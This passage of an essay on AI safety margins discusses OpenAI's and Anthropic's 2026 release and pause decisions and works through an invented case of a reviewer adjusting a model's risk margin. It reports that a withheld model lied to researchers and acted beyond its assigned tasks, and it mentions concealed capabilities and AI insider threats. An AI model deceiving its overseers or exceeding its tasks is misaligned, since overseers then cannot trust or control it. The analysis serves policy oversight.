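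OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development once a model reached the Critical level, regardless of release plans. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI reached its conclusion one evening and published it the next day, and safety margins should rise that quickly. But the framework lets OpenAI's leadership reject its safety group's recommendations, so even this rule depends on the judgement of people who want to release the model.

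By September, OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level and released it. The designation raised the estimate of the model's capabilities, and the safeguards were meant to reduce the risk. A reviewer would still have to ask whether anyone had tested those safeguards well enough to justify a smaller margin.

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and confirmed the decision on 28 September (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which relies on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*.

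OpenAI deserves credit for this decision, which required a sacrifice and rested on what looks like good evidence. But the decision also relied on a standard that outsiders can't see. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later, nobody outside the company could check that the standard had stayed the same and that the new model had met it.

Anthropic's safety policy has a research threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Zinner reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that in a 10 November filing, Anthropic told investors it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

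The policy covers a doubling that Anthropic will "observe or expect", so its rule allowed Anthropic to act on a forecast, though deciding what to expect took judgement. Acting on a forecast makes sense here because faster progress shows up in test scores only after the research behind them is finished. Anthropic had acknowledged in a filing on 2 November that it had missed such an acceleration until after it happened. Its method had detected the change later than expected, which is a reason to set a larger margin next time.

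The forecast's weakness is that outsiders can't check it. Redactions kept METR from describing some material, including forecasts for future models. This matters less for raising a margin than for lowering one, since a company gains little by inventing bad news about itself. But someone will eventually have to decide whether the forecast came true, and they will need to know what it was.

Crossing the threshold also required less than a reader might expect. Zinner explains that it brings in plans to record critical development work, search for threats from insiders (including AI systems) and test alignment more systematically. The more demanding measures remain recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic won't commit to them on its own.

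**The pause on general releases.** On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed voluntary steps that went further. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and was moving more than 100 people to alignment, security and safeguards work. Anthropic can extend the delay to its next training run, described earlier, if it isn't satisfied by January. ABC News (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, adds that no specific incident or security concern prompted that delay.

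The release pause rightly ends when the safeguard classifiers improve rather than on a set date, but there is no published threshold for how much they must improve. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the paused launches as voluntary, so Anthropic can also decide alone when the classifiers are good enough.

In these cases, written rules worked best for dangers the company had foreseen, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Dangers nobody had written down, such as agents organising on a message board, required judgement. A reviewer can use both by borrowing from Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks, which lets staff raise a level but not lower it. The reviewer could then use judgement to widen a margin at any time, but could narrow it again only with evidence that meets the published standard.

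### A break-in at Cedar

Cedar, the invented company from the previous section, can serve its model only to vetted organisations, with a margin of 15. In the third month, one of its customers, a security firm, runs the model in software of its own while testing a client's network. The model enters the network of another company by mistake and gets much further than Cedar's tests suggested it could. The firm stops it before it does any damage. Cedar reports the near miss two days later. (All the details and numbers are again illustrations.)

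Nobody yet knows why it happened. The testers may have missed an ability, the model may have hidden one, or a safeguard may have failed. The reviewer provisionally restores all three components to their defaults of 2.5, 2 and 2. With the earlier figures for the other two, the margin becomes

1.83 × 2.5 × 2 × 1.5 × 2 ≈ 28.

Cedar also raises its risk estimate by half, from 1 in 1.5 million to 1 in 1 million, because the model is more capable than Cedar thought. The release is now at almost three times the limit. Cedar blocks customers from running the model in their own agent software, and the reviewer accepts that this cuts the risk by two-thirds.

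Two weeks later, outside investigators find that the security firm had typed the wrong network address, so the model was following its instructions. In Cedar's original tests, the model had tried hard but lost track of long attacks. The firm's software let it keep notes, using a method researchers had published before those tests, so the ability counts as under-elicitation rather than a later gain. The reviewer restores the credit for concealment and safeguards but leaves under-elicitation at 2.5, which brings the margin down to 21.

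Cedar then pays for a new independent team to repeat the tests with note-taking software. Scores level off, but the earlier team's miss has weakened the record, so the evidence gets half credit instead of three-quarters. Cedar keeps three-quarters of that credit, the factor falls to 1.77, and the margin returns to about 15.

| Stage | Risk estimate | Margin | Estimate × margin (limit: 1 in 100,000) |
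|---|---|---|---|
| Original ruling | 1 in 1.5 million | 15 | 1 in 100,000 |
| After the near miss | 1 in 1 million | 28 | 1 in 36,000 |
| Customers' agent software blocked | 1 in 3 million | 28 | 1 in 107,000 |
| Cause established | 1 in 3 million | 21 | 1 in 143,000 |
| New independent tests | 1 in 3 million | 15 | 1 in 200,000 |

Cedar now asks to unblock its customers' software because the margin is back where it started, but the reviewer refuses. Without the block, the estimate would be 1 in 1 million, and a margin of 15 would raise it to 1 in 67,000, which is still over the limit. The new tests removed the extra doubt about the model's ability, but the model is still as capable as the near miss showed.

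If Cedar had kept quiet instead of reporting promptly, and the reviewer had heard from the security firm, Cedar would also have lost its credits for later gains, concealment and safeguards, because all three rest partly on its own account. The margin would have gone back to 30, and Cedar would have had to find someone else to produce most of the evidence again.
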